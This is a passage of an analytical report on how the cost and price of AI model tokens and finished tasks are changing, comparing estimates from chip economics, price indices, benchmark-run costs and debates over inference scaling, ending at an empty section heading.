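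Some companies build chips that keep the weights in SRAM, a very fast memory on the chip itself. Nvidia's version, the Groq LP30, has roughly ten times the memory speed of a Vera Rubin chip but holds only 500 megabytes. At 8 bits per weight, the weights of Kimi K2.6 would fill about 2,000 of these chips, and the KV cache would need more space. Davies and colleagues found that SRAM designs can answer individual users faster but that conventional memory produces more tokens per dollar and per watt, so SRAM chips are mostly useful for selling faster responses. Nvidia also announced a cheaper chip for prefill, Rubin CPX, in September 2025, but didn't mention it at the conference six months later.

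Ordinary new generations of chips are a more dependable source of savings. A Vera Rubin chip costs $3.57 an hour to own, nearly twice as much as a GB200, but it processes enough extra tokens to make each one cheaper. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that it cuts the cost per token by a factor of 1.5 at speeds up to 100 tokens a second per user, and by a factor of 3 at 200. They relied on early results from the cloud company CoreWeave and hadn't verified them.

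NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports a far larger reduction, with a cost per token up to 35 times lower on Rubin than on GB300 racks. Nvidia measured it on long coding sessions, where Rubin's larger and faster memory should help most, whereas CoreWeave used short requests. The largest ratios can also come from comparing the machines at speeds the older one can barely reach. In CoreWeave's data, Rubin's advantage over the GB300 jumps to a factor of 5 at 300 tokens a second per user, the fastest speed the GB300 can manage. Customers who don't need such speeds should expect a much smaller reduction than 35-fold.

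### Smaller models trained for longer

A developer can also make each token cheaper to produce by spending more up front to train a smaller model to the same quality. If the extra training cost $100 million and saved 5 cents per million tokens, the developer would break even after 2 quadrillion tokens, about a week of the world's current use. As people use AI more, developers can justify spending more on such training.

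A model of a given size can only learn so much, but nobody has shown where that limit lies, and better training data and methods keep moving it. Developers can also train a small model on the output of a large one, so each new frontier model can help improve the cheaper ones. Better small models lower the cost of a given quality of work, but they lower the average cost of a token only if customers settle for them.

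### One-off and repeatable gains

Lower precision, speculative decoding and caching are essentially one-off gains. A provider that has already moved from 16 bits to 4 can't make the same saving again, and caching can't save any more once all of the input is cached. Sparser models and compressed attention may be able to cut costs a few more times.

Software tuning is harder to classify. SemiAnalysis compared the cost of running models on the same types of chip with the cost 30 to 60 days earlier. It had fallen in ten of eleven cases, by between 21 and 81 per cent. The fastest of these declines can't continue, because an 81 per cent drop every two months would make tokens about 20,000 times cheaper within a year. Engineers find the large savings soon after a new model or chip arrives, and further large savings have to wait for the next one.

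The gains from new chips and better training can be repeated, but memory limits the chips' performance. From 2012 to 2022 the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold and their memory speed only 17-fold, according to Ma and Patterson. Memory speed therefore grew about 33 per cent a year, or 2.3-fold over three years. The price per gigabyte of the specialised memory that AI chips use also rose 35 per cent between 2023 and 2025.

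*The Next 1000x Cost Saving of LLM* is an optimistic attempt to add all this up. It forecasts these factors of improvement over the three years from November 2025:

| Source of saving | For today's applications | For applications expected in three years |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 2 | 2 |
| Chip manufacturing and design | 1.25 | 2 |
| Specialised chips and mixed systems | 2.5 | 5 |
| Models and algorithms | 4 | 10 |
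| Software around agents | 4 | 10 |
| All combined | 100 | 2,000 |

The last source mostly reduces the number of tokens a job needs, not the cost of each token. Without it, the total gains are 25-fold for today's applications and 200-fold for future ones. Hardware is also forecast to become 1.5 to 2 times as expensive, which would make tokens about 13 to 17 times cheaper for today's applications and 100 to 130 times cheaper for future ones. These reductions may still be overestimates, because the forecast's example of a specialised chip was Rubin CPX.

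A provider starting from the 11 cents SemiAnalysis measured would need to cut its costs 600-fold to sell tokens at Gartner's implied price with a 10 per cent margin. The forecast reduction falls short of that by a factor of about 40 for today's applications and about 5 for future ones.

### From cost to price

The costs so far are for chips that are always busy. A chip that sits idle half the time costs the same per hour but produces half as many tokens, so each token costs twice as much. Providers need some spare capacity because demand peaks during working hours and users want answers right away.

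The price also includes a margin, which pays for training, research and staff as well as profit. Moonshot charges $4 per million output tokens for its Kimi K2.6 model, so a request with 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens brings in 0.4 cents from the output alone. The chips for that request cost about 0.1 cents at SemiAnalysis's measured throughput and the hourly rate for a large cloud company. Epoch AI nevertheless guesses that Moonshot sells the model at close to cost. Both could be right, because the chips would cost 0.3 cents at $5.45 an hour, and 0.6 cents if they were also idle half the time.

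Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's models have a gross margin of 50 per cent, so their price is twice their cost. At a margin of 80 per cent, the price would be five times the cost. A company that lets its margin fall from 80 to 50 per cent can therefore cut its prices by 60 per cent, even if its cost of producing tokens stays the same.

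## How fast token prices are falling

Estimates of how fast token prices are falling range from 7 per cent a year to 900-fold a year. After three years, tokens that cost a dollar today would cost about 80 cents at the slowest rate and roughly a billionth of a dollar at the fastest. Analysts get different answers mainly because some track the price of one model, some track the cheapest way to get a given quality of work, and others track the price of whatever customers buy.

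### One price cut, three answers

In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5, its flagship at the time, at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. Eleven weeks later it released a budget model, GPT-5.6 Luna, at $1 and $6. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) compares the two on the 23 benchmarks that OpenAI reported for both. Luna scored higher on only 9, but those included 7 of the 10 that test professional and agentic work. It was far worse at recalling details from long texts, scoring 41.3 per cent against GPT-5.5's 81.5 per cent.

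At list prices, a company whose tokens are three-quarters input would pay an average of $11.25 per million tokens for GPT-5.5 and $2.25 for Luna.

The list price of GPT-5.5 hasn't fallen, assuming OpenAI leaves it alone. If the company moves half its tokens to Luna, its effective price drops by 40 per cent, to $6.75. The quality-adjusted price has fallen 80 per cent for work that Luna does equally well with the same number of tokens, but it hasn't changed for searching long documents. If the price kept falling 80 per cent every eleven weeks, it would fall about 2,000-fold in a year, because it would be divided by five nearly five times.

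### The cheapest model that is good enough

Most published rates describe how fast the price falls for the cheapest model that reaches a fixed benchmark score. In an early example, *Welcome to LLMflation* (2024), Guido Appenzeller of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz estimated that the price of a model of equivalent performance was falling about tenfold a year.

In 2025 Epoch AI measured how fast the price of reaching a given score fell on six benchmarks. For each record score, its analysts listed the models that later matched or beat it at a new lowest price, then fitted a constant rate of decline to those prices. The rates ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. For GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the rate was 40-fold a year.

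The GPT-4 series contains only six prices, each an average that assumes three input tokens for every output token. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and GPT-4 Turbo cost $15 that November. The price fell to $6 with Mistral Large in February 2024, 50 cents with Claude 3 Haiku in March, 13 cents with Gemini 1.5 Flash in May and 12 cents with Microsoft's Phi 4 in December.

The price fell 312-fold in the 21 months from GPT-4 to Phi 4, or about 27-fold a year. The published rate is higher because the fitted line starts at $53, above GPT-4's actual price, and ends at 8 cents, below Phi 4's. Nearly all of the fall had happened by May 2024.

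The 900-fold rate is based on even less data. It matches the series for the price of reaching GPT-4o's score on the same science questions, which consists of four prices over seven months, from $7.50 in May 2024 to 12 cents in December. The price fell 63-fold in that time, but to fall 900-fold in a year, it would have had to keep falling at the same pace for another five months.

Price series that cover longer periods show slower declines. The price of a model that matches GPT-3's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from $60 per million tokens in November 2021 to 7 cents in October 2024. That is about a tenfold drop each year, the same as Appenzeller's estimate.

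Epoch AI's choice of starting points helps explain the high rates. Each series begins when one model has just set a record and its developer can charge a premium for it. Then competitors catch up, small models reach the same score, and the price collapses, leaving much less room for further cuts.

Prices since then support this explanation. If the price of GPT-4-level performance had kept falling 40-fold a year from Phi 4's 12 cents, it would have reached about a tenth of a cent by March 2026. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) collected the prices of 318 models that month. The cheapest, regardless of quality, cost 1 cent per million input tokens, about ten times the price the trend implied for GPT-4-level performance.

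One estimate based on coding benchmarks has costs halving every two months, or falling 64-fold a year, which is close to Epoch AI's median rate. At that pace, work that cost $100 at the end of 2024 would cost about 2 cents at the end of 2026.

### The cost of running a whole benchmark

Epoch AI left reasoning models out of its study because they generate so many more tokens that comparing them by token price would be misleading. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) included them by calculating what each model cost to run on an entire benchmark. It multiplied the number of tokens the model used by the lowest price available at the time, taken from archived web pages for April 2024 to November 2025.

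They fitted the same equation to three benchmarks:

log(cost) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time

The logit is the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, so it gives more weight to each extra percentage point as scores approach 100 per cent. Since the equation accounts for the score, *c* measures how fast the cost falls for models with the same score. The main estimates exclude any model that an earlier model beat on both score and cost.

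The cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on competition maths. On SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real software bugs, it fell 4.7-fold, but that estimate uses only 13 data points. Its 90 per cent confidence interval runs from a 32-fold annual fall to an annual rise of nearly 50 per cent. When Gundlach and colleagues included every model in their data, the three rates dropped to 3.8-fold, 7.0-fold and 1.6-fold a year.

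The rate also depended heavily on the score. Costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores on the science questions, but only 1.7-fold for the lowest band, which small models had reached long before. Rates can also differ widely between two maths tests. Erol and colleagues (2025), whose results Gundlach and colleagues cite, found that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one test and 3.2-fold on the other.

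Gundlach and colleagues say their rates are lower than Epoch AI's because they count the extra tokens that newer models use, leave out the market's first years, and have nearly ten times as many models per benchmark. The extra tokens may explain less of the gap than the other two differences. When Epoch AI checked six of its trends against the full cost of running the benchmark, the largest difference was between 400-fold and 200-fold a year. But those trends left out reasoning models, so the check isn't conclusive.

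### How much of the fall comes from better algorithms

Prices can fall because chips get cheaper, because sellers accept lower margins, or because models and software need less computation for the same result. Gundlach and colleagues separated these causes by looking at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies sell access to the same open model, so none of them can charge much more than the cost of running it. A fall in the price of open models should therefore mostly reflect lower costs.

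They divided the rate for open models by the improvement in hardware prices and attributed the rest to algorithms. If the difference between the rates for all models and for open models represents competition, the annual factors are as follows:

| Source of the fall | Science questions | Competition maths |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
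| All combined | 5.3 | 11.7 |

Because the factors multiply, each factor's share of the fall is calculated from its logarithm. Algorithms account for about 70 per cent of the fall on science questions and 48 per cent on maths. Their contribution is slightly more than threefold a year on both benchmarks, and the results differ mostly in how much competition contributed.

The choice of hardware figure barely changes the estimated factor for algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the cost of computing falls 30 per cent a year. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 49 per cent a year since 2023. Using that figure instead would lower the factor to about 3.1.

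The choice of models matters much more. Among all open models, including those that cheaper and better ones had already overtaken, the same calculation gives a factor of 1.9 for maths and 0.85 for science questions, which means that the cost of answering science questions rose. The threefold yearly fall therefore describes the best open models at each date, and even for those the confidence intervals run from about 1.5 to 7 or 8.

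"Algorithms" is also a loose label for what remains after the division. It covers better training data, sparser models and small models trained on the output of large ones, along with the serving methods described in the previous section. If companies running open models cut their margins during the period, that counts as algorithmic progress too. Du attributes 103.7 per cent of the fall in costs to a similar remainder and a slightly negative share to hardware, but didn't separate out competition, so the two results are compatible.

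Some analysts think algorithms are improving much faster. The forum post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* is about catch-up progress, which is how quickly developers get better at matching a capability an earlier model already had. A commenter agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up progress but thought the post's estimate was too high, partly because test questions leak into training data and developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks.

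### The average model on sale

A customer can always switch to the cheapest adequate model, but many don't. Zhu measured what happened to prices across the market, using a method that statisticians have long applied to computers, another product that keeps improving while its price stays roughly the same. Zhu combined scores from 64 benchmarks into one capability number for each model and fitted this equation to list prices from January 2025 to July 2026:

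log(price) = constant + β × capability + month effect + error

In the equation, β measures how much more sellers charge for a more capable model, and the month effects track how the price of a fixed level of capability changed. In a typical month, a model cost about 75 per cent more than one that was one standard deviation less capable. Over the 18 months, the average model on sale became about 1.5 standard deviations more capable, while the average list price rose about 7 per cent a year. The quality-adjusted price therefore fell 40 per cent a year, entirely because better models arrived at similar prices.

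The list prices of models already on sale fell only 7 per cent a year. Companies usually release a better model at about the same price rather than cut the price of an existing one, so an index that follows each model separately doesn't measure the improvement.

The first version of Zhu's paper estimated that quality-adjusted prices fell 52 per cent a year and that prices for unchanged models fell about 10 per cent a year. Zhu replaced those figures because the prices for the final month, August 2026, came from a different source, and this change caused most of that month's apparent drop. The median price change among models priced in both July and August was zero.

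The 40 per cent estimate is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 10 to 59 per cent. It also gives every listing the same weight, however few people use it. Zhu calculated a simpler version of the index for 56 models whose use on the marketplace OpenRouter was on record for 2025. It fell about 7-fold a year with the models weighted equally, and more than 21-fold with them weighted by the tokens customers used. Buyers had apparently moved towards the models that offered the best value, so the headline index may understate what they gained. But data on 56 models from one marketplace over one year are too limited to correct the index.

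Du grouped models by price and market position instead of adjusting for quality. Using 62 list prices from 2020 to 2026, Du estimated that prices halve every 1.1 years for economy models (a fall of 47 per cent a year), 1.55 years for mid-range models (36 per cent) and 3.59 years for flagships (18 per cent).

Du's method probably understates the decline. Du defines a flagship as a model that costs more than about $5 per million input tokens, so a top model that launches at $4 counts as mid-range and can't lower the flagship average. The trends also fit the data loosely, especially for flagships, where the trend explains only 3 per cent of the variation in price.

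### Price wars and short windows

Prices fell unusually fast in 2024. Du found that the trend changed most sharply in May 2024. That month OpenAI released GPT-4o at $5 per million input tokens, a sixth of GPT-4's original price, and the Chinese company DeepSeek entered the market at 14 cents. Du's index of quality per dollar doubled in the year to early 2024 and then quadrupled by the end of 2024. Over the following year it rose by only 3.5 per cent.

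Epoch AI's data end in February 2025, soon after the price war. When Epoch AI excluded data from before January 2024, the median rate of price decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year. It warned that the fastest declines might not persist.

Zhu's data begin as the price war was ending, and they show a much slower decline even for the cheapest models. The lowest price fell 37 per cent a year among models above the median capability of January 2025, and 57 per cent a year among those above the 75th percentile. Epoch AI used a similar method to get its median of 50-fold, so the choice to study the cheapest models rather than the average one can't explain most of the gap. Zhu's capability scale and Epoch AI's individual benchmarks aren't directly comparable, but the difference in period probably matters more.

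Even within Zhu's 18 months, most of the fall came in a few sudden drops. Half of the total fall came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. Starting the calculation a month later, which leaves out the February drop, lowers the annual rate of decline from 40 to 35 per cent. The index didn't fall between January and July 2026. It may not include GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI released on 9 July, because some models enter the data a month after launch.

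### Models tuned to benchmarks

Every quality-adjusted price relies on test scores, and developers have strong reasons to raise those scores. If a cheap new model was trained on the test questions, it can match an older flagship on the benchmark without matching it on real work. The measured price of that quality then falls faster than the actual price.

Zhu looked for signs of leaked questions in the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models on the capability scale. Six of the nine that Zhu could test gave different results for models from different years, even at the same overall capability. Leaked questions would produce that pattern, but so would other differences between old and new models.

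Removing the six benchmarks barely changed the ranking of the models, but it changed the distances between them, and the price index depends on those distances. The estimated annual fall in prices shrank from 40 to 29 per cent, and its interval then included zero. With an alternative correction for measurement error, the estimate shrank from 53 to 30 per cent.

### What businesses pay

Ramp's averages show what companies paid after discounts, caching and changes of model. The average fell 41 per cent between March and September 2026, to 68 cents per million tokens. That is about a 15-fold fall from $10 in March 2024, or 2.9-fold a year, although the figures come from separate reports and Ramp may not have calculated the average the same way in each. In November, Ramp reported a further drop of 21 per cent in one month. That would compound to 17-fold a year, but one month is too short a period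 to annualise safely, as are Luna's eleven weeks.

Ramp's customers paid an average of $1.42 per million tokens for GPT-5.5, about an eighth of the $11.25 in the example above. Since even uncached input costs $5 per million at the standard rate, most of their tokens were probably cached.

More caching may be one reason Ramp's average dropped sharply from March 2026 while Zhu's index of list prices was flat until July. Companies could also move routine work to cheaper models or negotiate discounts, and none of that appears in Zhu's data.

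Ramp's average doesn't adjust for quality. The typical token a business bought in September 2026 came from a far better model than one bought in March 2024, so the price of the same quality of work must have fallen more than 15-fold.

### The newest models

The price of the best available model fell and then rose. The table shows list prices for OpenAI's leading general-purpose models, averaged using Epoch AI's mix of three input tokens to one output token.

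| Model | Date | List price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2021 | $60.00 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $37.50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $15.00 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $7.50 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | $11.25 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | $16.00 |

GPT-6.2 Astra costs more than twice as much per token as GPT-4o did at launch, and slightly more than GPT-4 Turbo did three years earlier. It can do far more than either, so its quality-adjusted price is much lower. But for a customer who always buys the newest flagship, token prices have not fallen since 2023.

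Some of the increase came with reasoning models. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1 in late 2024. Early the next year, DeepSeek offered a reasoning model, R1, for 55 cents, and OpenAI then released o1-pro, a more powerful version of o1, at $150. Du takes R1's low price as evidence that o1's price reflected market power more than cost. But R1 may have cost less to run, or DeepSeek may have accepted a loss to win customers, so the low price doesn't prove that o1 had a large margin.

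Anthropic's prices have recently risen. The forum essay *Commodifying thinking* gives a price of $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable, ten times that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Claude Fable 5.2 now costs $40, the same as GPT-6.2 Astra.

Expensive new models can cancel much of the savings from cheap ones. If the company in the earlier example kept half its work on Luna and moved the other half from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, its average price would rise from $6.75 to $9.13. Its bill could rise faster than the token price, because the best models also tend to use more tokens. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model held the record on a benchmark rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year.

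### Three more years at each rate

The table shows how much cheaper tokens would become if each rate continued for three years. The row for benchmark runs gives the cost per run, which also depends on how many tokens each run uses, and the row for algorithms covers only the part of the fall due to algorithms.

| What the rate measures | Annual fall | Times cheaper after three years |
|---|---|---|
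| List prices of unchanged models (Zhu) | 7% | 1.2 |
| List prices of flagships (Du) | 18% | 1.8 |
| Quality-adjusted list prices (Zhu) | 40% | 4.6 |
| List prices of economy models (Du) | 47% | 6.6 |
| Quality-adjusted list prices, Zhu's replaced estimate | 52% | 9 |
| Average price businesses paid, March 2024 to September 2026 (Ramp) | 2.9-fold | 25 |
| Algorithms alone (Gundlach and colleagues) | 3-fold | 27 |
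| Cost of a benchmark run at a fixed score (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5- to 10-fold | 125 to 1,000 |
| Equivalent performance (Appenzeller) | 10-fold | 1,000 |
| GPT-4's level on science questions (Epoch AI) | 40-fold | 64,000 |
| Coding benchmarks, halving every two months | 64-fold | 262,000 |
| Fastest benchmark trend (Epoch AI) | 900-fold | 729 million |

Someone waiting for a particular job to become affordable should look at the price of a fixed level of performance, because they can switch as soon as any model does the job cheaply. The rates from Gundlach and colleagues are the best guide, since they include recent data and cover every token. Zhu's index is better for a statistician who wants to separate inflation from improvement across the whole market. A company that always uses the newest flagship model should plan for token prices to rise in some years.

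A revenue forecast needs the effective price, because customers spend much of the saving from cheaper tokens on better models. That is why Ramp's average has fallen 2.9-fold a year and not 40-fold. A forecast that used the price of GPT-4's level of performance would assume that customers keep buying 2023's quality as its price falls.

The effective price would have to fall 15-fold a year for three years to get from September's $0.68 per million tokens to the $0.0002 that Gartner's estimate implies. The rates in the table that are fast enough are all for the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score, and the two from Epoch AI date mostly from the price war of 2024. If Ramp's average keeps falling 2.9-fold a year, businesses will pay about $0.027 per million tokens in September 2029, or 135 times the implied price.

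## The price of a finished task

The price of a token is only part of what a customer pays to get something done. The cost of a finished task also depends on how many tokens the model uses and how often it succeeds:

price per task = tokens per attempt × price per token ÷ success rate

Dividing by the success rate accounts for retries. A model that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, and one that succeeds 80 per cent of the time needs 1.25.

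Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens, uses 50,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Each attempt costs 50 cents, so each finished task costs 62.5 cents on average. Its successor costs half as much per token, but it reasons at length and uses 200,000 tokens per attempt, so each attempt costs $1. Even with a success rate of 90 per cent, the average cost per finished task rises to $1.11, 78 per cent more than before.

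The formula assumes that someone can spot a failure for free. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) prices a job of 60,000 input and 12,000 output tokens at 13 cents per attempt with GPT-5.6 Luna and $1.20 with Claude Mythos 5. If Luna succeeded 65 per cent of the time and Mythos 90 per cent, a finished job would cost 20 cents with Luna and $1.33 with Mythos. But adding PitchBook's failure cost of $17 for each failed attempt raises the price to $9.36 with Luna and $3.22 with Mythos, so Luna becomes more expensive even though its tokens are cheaper.

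Many published costs per task are costs per attempt. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests AI models, divides the total cost of running its collection of benchmarks, the Intelligence Index, by the number of tasks, including those the model got wrong. ARC Prize (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6 per cent on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $2.20 per puzzle, which works out to $5.85 per puzzle solved.

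### Why tasks take more tokens

Models that reason before they answer write far more than their predecessors. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic trained to reason, with its probable base model. On a set of hard maths problems, the training raised the score by 6 percentage points with the number of tokens held equal. Letting the model write up to 30 times as much added another 28 points. Longer answers accounted for 82 per cent of the gain on that test, 63 per cent on the science questions of GPQA Diamond and 92 per cent on a mock maths competition. Each doubling of the tokens added about the same number of points, so each further point took more tokens than the last.

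Agents use more tokens too, partly because they reread their growing context at every step. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) analysed eight leading models on SWE-bench Verified. Fixing a bug as an agent took significantly more tokens than solving a coding problem in a single answer or discussing one in a chat. Gartner's earlier estimate of 5 to 30 times as many tokens as a chatbot covers agents in general.

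Some systems also attempt a problem several times in parallel and choose the most common answer. Kaliaperumal tried this with a small open model on 100 school maths problems. A single answer was right on 58 problems and a vote among four was right on 62, a difference that could be due to chance. The vote used about four times as many tokens, so each correct answer cost about 3.7 times as much. At least one of the four answers was right on 79 problems, so a reliable way to identify correct answers would have made the extra attempts much more useful.

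Customers can often choose how much a model reasons. According to Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 writes 11 times as many output tokens at its highest effort setting as at its lowest, and its Intelligence Index score rises from 58 to 66. Gaining the last point of that score raises the cost per task from $2.72 to $3.76.

More reasoning can also save money if it leads to fewer wasted steps. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. GPT-6 Astra scored 35 per cent for about $50,000 with reasoning turned off, and 63 per cent for about $26,000 at the highest reasoning setting, as ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

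Gartner forecasts that the cost of an agentic workflow will rise more than fivefold through 2028, because it expects the extra tokens to outweigh falling prices. Gartner doesn't give a starting year, but from mid-2026 the cost would roughly double each year. If the average token price kept falling 2.9-fold a year, as it has for Ramp's customers, each workflow would need about 60 times as many tokens by the end of 2028 to reach that cost. It would need fewer if agents also moved to more expensive models, as Gartner expects. The forecast doesn't describe the price of a fixed task, because the workflows become more complex over time.

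In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord estimates that the number of tokens per task rose about 100,000-fold in seven years for the longest software tasks that models could do. Those tasks went from a few seconds of human work to a few hours. If they went from two seconds to two hours, a 3,600-fold increase, tokens per hour of human work would have risen only about 28-fold.

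### Ord's argument about the hardest tasks

Ord worries that further progress will depend mainly on inference, which developers have to pay for on every task.

Developers can improve a reasoning model by giving it more reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards correct answers, or by letting it write longer answers, which takes more inference. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares the two using OpenAI's results for its reasoning models. o1's score on a maths exam rose from about 20 to 80 per cent with 100 times as much inference, but only from about 33 to 66 per cent with 100 times as much reinforcement learning. Matching the gain from inference would therefore take another hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning, or 10,000 times as much in total. Ord concludes that most future gains from this approach will require orders of magnitude more reasoning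 tokens.

In his essay on agents, Ord looks for signs that the hardest tasks are already becoming too expensive. He uses data from METR, a research organisation that measures each model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Ord divides the cost of a task of that length by the number of human hours to get an hourly rate.

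A human software engineer cost at least $120 an hour in METR's data. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 cost 40 cents an hour at the budgets where they gave the best value, and OpenAI's o3 cost $40. The rates were much higher near the limits of the models' ability, at $13 for Grok 4, $120 for GPT-5 on two-hour tasks and $350 for o3 on 1.5-hour tasks. Models with longer time horizons also tended to have higher hourly rates. Ord calls this moderate evidence that the hourly cost of the longest tasks models can do is rising exponentially.

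Ord acknowledges weaknesses in the evidence. METR estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from the price of o1, so the true rates could be several times lower. The chart also covers only a few models, and Ord didn't plot their hourly costs against their release dates. The comparison of Sonnet models shows only what happened when Anthropic first added reasoning, not what later generations gained.

### Epoch AI's reply

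Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that a difficult task can be expensive when a model first manages it, but argues that the cost soon falls. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard maths problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Token use fell about ninefold, but GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold. This is the reverse of the example at the start of this section, because the price per task fell even though the token price rose.

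A threefold fall in price in eight months is about fivefold in a year. Epoch AI puts the general trend very roughly at 5- to 10-fold a year. At tenfold a year, a job that cost $50,000 when an AI could first do it would cost $500 two years later.

One pair of results isn't enough to establish a rate, though. OpenAI's o4-mini ran at high effort and GPT-5.2 at low effort, so the starting cost probably came from a model near its limit, where extra points are most expensive. Epoch AI also warns that small models trained on the output of larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work, and that very small models may never make capable general agents. We also can't tell from this example whether the cost of the best available score was rising at the same time.

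Epoch AI makes a stronger objection to the 10,000-fold figure for reinforcement learning. Ord had to read the slopes off a few points on a chart with no numbers on its horizontal axes. Later OpenAI models gave broadly similar results, but better training methods could change the slope. A newer method gained more than twice as much from each increase in training as an older one in one smaller experiment.

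Ord and Epoch AI partly describe different things. Ord also expects the cost of a new capability to fall after a while, and Epoch AI agrees that the first users may pay a lot. Both trends appear in the benchmark data from Gundlach and colleagues, where the cost of reaching a fixed score fell while the cost of running the record-holding model rose.

### Longer tasks or less efficient models?

A model may cost more per task because the tasks are longer, in which case a person would charge more for them too. It may also cost more because it uses more compute for the same work, which would make it less competitive with people. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* illustrates the difference with invented data.

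A LessWrong essay, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting …*, tests it with METR's data. It estimates that leading models complete tasks at their time horizon for about 3 per cent of the human cost, and that this share is not rising with newer models. Limiting spending to 1/32 of the human cost barely slows progress, and the time horizon still doubles about every three months.

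The essay also finds that Ord's hourly rates are too high. A model's measured time horizon depends partly on its successes at much longer tasks, so reaching that horizon takes a budget large enough to pay for those tasks. Dividing that budget by the shorter horizon inflates the hourly rate. GPT-5's successful attempts at tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, while Ord's method requires a budget of more than $10. Across the models, the method overstated hourly costs by a factor of 9 to 64.

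The 3 per cent figure is probably too low for typical work, because it counts only successful attempts and models tend to succeed at the cheaper tasks. Including failures raised the costs of o1-preview, o1 and o3, but had little effect on those of most other models.

The essay's evidence on whether AI is becoming less competitive with people is better than Ord's, because it uses the costs of individual tasks. But if AI keeps costing the same share of human pay, longer tasks will still cost more. At 3 per cent of human pay of $120 an hour, a two-hour task costs $7.20 and a year's work of 2,000 hours costs $7,200. If the time horizon doubled every three months for three years, the longest feasible task would cost about 4,000 times as much as the longest one now. Ord is probably right that the hardest tasks will cost more, but mainly because they will be longer.

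### Costs in 2026

The cost of reaching a given score is still falling quickly. Kaliaperumal reports that in July, Claude Opus 5 came within half a per cent of Claude Fable 5's best result on CursorBench, a coding benchmark, at half the cost per task. Artificial Analysis found that in September, GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 on the Intelligence Index for roughly $1.50 per task, about 40 per cent of the cost. Astra's tokens, however, cost 2.5 times as much as those of GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier OpenAI model.

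Better software can make a task cheaper even with the same model. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two setups. In the first, the model carried forward only the notes it saved. In the second, it could also reuse its hidden reasoning from earlier requests, and it needed 49 per cent fewer tokens on the games it solved in both setups. Its best score was 62.7 per cent for about $26,000 with the first setup and 99.9 per cent for about $19,000 with the second.

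Getting the best result from a company's newest model can still cost more than before. At maximum effort, Fable 5.1 costs $3.76 per Intelligence Index task, up from $3.14 for Fable 5, because it writes about 1.7 times as many output tokens. Artificial Analysis estimates that each task would have cost $5.16 if Anthropic had not cut the price of reading cached input by 75 per cent.

Work at the limit of what models can do can cost far more. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five models one attempt at each of 68 unsolved maths problems, with a budget of $300 per problem. The models had to produce proofs that a computer could check. GPT-6 Astra solved two, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. Further attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five (Epoch AI, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026).

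| What the cost includes | Total cost | Problems solved | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the two successful attempts in the benchmark run | $465 | 2 | $233 |
| Every attempt in Astra's benchmark run | about $20,000 | 2 | about $10,000 |
| Every attempt by Astra, including those with larger budgets | over $220,000 | 5 | over $44,000 |

The average success rate combines problems with very different success rates. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts, at a cost of $47 to $271 per attempt. It made 172 attempts at the problems it never solved, and the formula gives no price for those problems because the success rate is zero. Retrying is worthwhile only if the model has some chance of succeeding, and users may not know in advance whether it does.

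Companies often leave failures out of their announcements. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi quotes OpenAI's estimate that the tokens needed to solve the ten problems would cost roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) took this to mean $2,000 per problem and noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. Whether the estimate is per problem or for all ten, it is closer to the first row of the table than to the last.

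The hardest feasible task also changes quickly. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, many of them from a single OpenAI release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* page (2026).

### Which price a forecast should use

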